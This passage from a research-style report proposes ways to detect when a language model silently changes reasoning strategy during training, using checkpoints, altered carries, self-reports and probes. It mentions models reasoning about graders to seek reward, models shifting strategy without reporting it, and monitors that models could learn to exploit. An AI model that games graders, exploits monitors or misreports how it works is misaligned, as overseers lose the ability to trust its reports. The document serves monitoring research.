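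Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed the change. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Earlier research on the same run found that such reasoning became more common, so the result may depend on the task. A summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends testing checkpoints during training as well as the finished model.

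A strategy can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which rewards depended only on the quality of an action. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones.

### Following the same problems through training

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) give the clearest example of classifying the same problems at every stage. They gave small models questions about which of two things could be reached through a chain of statements. For 405 questions, they changed one link so that the other answer became correct. A model that follows the chain should change its answer, while one that relies on some other pattern may not.

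As training gradually replaced a GPT-2 model's written steps with internal ones, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% at epoch 11 to 90.6% at epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). But among the questions it got right, the share for which it also answered the changed version correctly fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Multiplying these figures shows that it answered both versions correctly in about 51% of pairs at epoch 11 and 26% at epoch 20.

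At a later checkpoint, the model got 97% right after edits that left the answer the same and 21% after edits that changed it, so the edits had not simply confused it. When Jin and colleagues delayed the switch to fully internal reasoning, the decline also came later, so the switch probably caused it. These models no longer wrote out their steps, so the result may not apply to models that do.

Different strategies can also produce the same average score. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to do arithmetic in an invented number system. In evaluation problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a number, and in inversion problems, it had to find the starting number from the result. It could work forwards from the start or backwards from the result. They trained one version on each strategy and a third on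 both:

| Strategies taught | Evaluation problems correct | Inversion problems correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 100% | 60–65% | about 80% |
| Backwards only | 55–60% | about 100% | about 80% |
| Both | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% |

The third version picked a strategy at random, and the last row's figures for each problem type are what one would expect from that. After further training that rewarded right answers on harder problems, it had learned which strategy suited which problem and got at least 95% right. The other two versions had only one strategy each and levelled off at about 60% and 50%.

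The researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and used a simple program to identify the strategy in each written solution. The program classified the strategy the model wrote down, which might not be the one it used. Here the scores support the classification, because each strategy did well on one kind of problem and poorly on the other.

### A design for monitoring a change of strategy

These studies and the research on children suggest how a developer could check whether a model has stopped using its written working. Suppose the model adds 347 + 285 in columns. It writes 7 + 5 = 12 and carries 1, then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and carries 1, then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which gives 632. The developer changes the first carry to 0 and lets the model continue from there. If the model uses the written carry, it should answer 622. If it answers 632, it has either ignored the carry or noticed the error, so the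 developer should also record whether it wrote a correction.

The researcher also makes the model answer the same problem without any working. Like the choice/no-choice method for pupils, this shows what the model can do when it has no say in how it works. The two results classify each problem:

| | Answer follows the changed carry | Answer stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without working | Model needs the working and uses it | Unclear; it may use other lines of the working |
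| Right without working | Model uses the working but can manage without it | Model probably doesn't use the working |

The researcher repeats this with the same problems at every checkpoint and keeps the results for each problem separate. The invented figures below show why. The last four columns give the share of answers that follow the changed carry:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Two-digit sums | Three-digit sums | Four-digit sums | Average |
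|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 96% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 96% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy never changes, so a developer who tracked only answers would miss the switch. For each kind of sum, the model suddenly stops relying on its working, but averaging across kinds makes the change look gradual. Averaging children's solution times misled psychologists in the same way.

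In real training too, a model's average error can fall smoothly even when it learns particular skills suddenly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, studied this in a model learning to add three-digit numbers. They could separate the digit positions by grouping examples whose errors fell at the same time. To find the examples that required carrying, they also had to separate the effects of different directions of change in the model's weights.

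A small shift between checkpoints could be chance if the test has few problems. With 50 problems of each kind, an observed share of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 200 problems, this falls to about 3.5 points.

Checkpoints also need to be close enough together to catch a short stage. Qwen3-32B's reports improved within 2,000 training steps, and a developer who saved a copy every 5,000 steps could miss that period completely. A practical approach is to save many checkpoints, test a few, and then test the ones around any change. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses statistical change-point detection to find when a model begins to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and the same methods could find a change of strategy.

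The loss of an old strategy deserves as much attention as the appearance of a new one. A mathematical analysis in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) suggests that rewarding right answers can discourage a correct strategy because it is less general than another. A model that loses such a strategy may have no other to use when the problems change.

### Adding the model's report and a probe

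At each checkpoint, the researcher also asks the model whether it used the carry it wrote. Suppose its answers stop following the carry at checkpoint 2 when the researcher changes it, but its reports still say until checkpoint 4 that it used the carry. Between those checkpoints, the model would have changed strategy without reporting it, as the children did. If its reports changed while its answers still followed the carry, it would only have learned a new description of the same strategy.

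A probe can add a third kind of evidence by reading the carry from the model's internal activity, but the model may not use what the probe finds. Kendiukhov warns that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. If a probe finds the correct carry while the answer follows the changed carry, the model resembles a child who gestures one strategy and uses another. To find out whether the model uses the internal carry, the researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

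Mendi and Bent have already compared the reason a model gave for joining a conversation with the reason that probes read from its internal activity. They also kept the probes out of the training reward. Developers should do the same with a monitor, so that the model doesn't learn to exploit it.

### Why time per token can't replace solution time

Solution times help identify children's strategies because counting usually takes them much longer than remembering. A standard language model passes every token through the same layers, so a remembered token and a calculated one take roughly the same computation. Differences in time per token mostly reflect the hardware, the length of the text so far and how many other requests the computer is handling. In Atkinson's experiment, each choice was a single token, so there was no useful solution time to measure.

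Total time is no better, because it depends mainly on how much the model writes. It is more like the time a child spends explaining than the time the child spends solving the problem.

The layer at which an answer becomes readable gives some indication of when the answer forms, but not of how many steps it took. Haiku worked on the size and last digit of a sum at the same time, so two calculations could fit into the same few layers. A closer substitute is the amount of reasoning a model needs before it can give the right answer, which Parekh and Goyal measured by making the model answer early. If that amount fell from six lines to none over training, the model would probably have learned to solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. Even this measure can't distinguish recall from a fast internal calculation.

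### What researchers have tested and what remains a proposal

Researchers have tried each part of the design on models, though mostly in separate studies and for other purposes:

| Part of the design | Tested on models | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent checkpoints | Krishnamurthy and colleagues saved one every 25 steps | Testing more closely around a change in how a model uses its working |
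| Classifying every problem | Jin and colleagues followed 405 pairs of questions | Doing this for written arithmetic |
| Problems that separate strategies | Højmark and colleagues set graders against people | Using changed carries to date a switch |
| Answers with and without steps | Singh and colleagues tracked both during training | Comparing the two for each problem and checkpoint |
| A probe beside the report | Mendi and Bent compared stated and internal reasons | Finding out which changes first |

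None of these studies combined all five parts. A sensible first trial would use a small model with known strategies, like the one that learned to work both forwards and backwards. Researchers could train it until it switched from one strategy to the other on a certain kind of problem, then give the records to a second team that didn't know when the switch had happened. If the second team could not find the switch, the design would be unlikely to work on a large model whose strategies nobody has listed.
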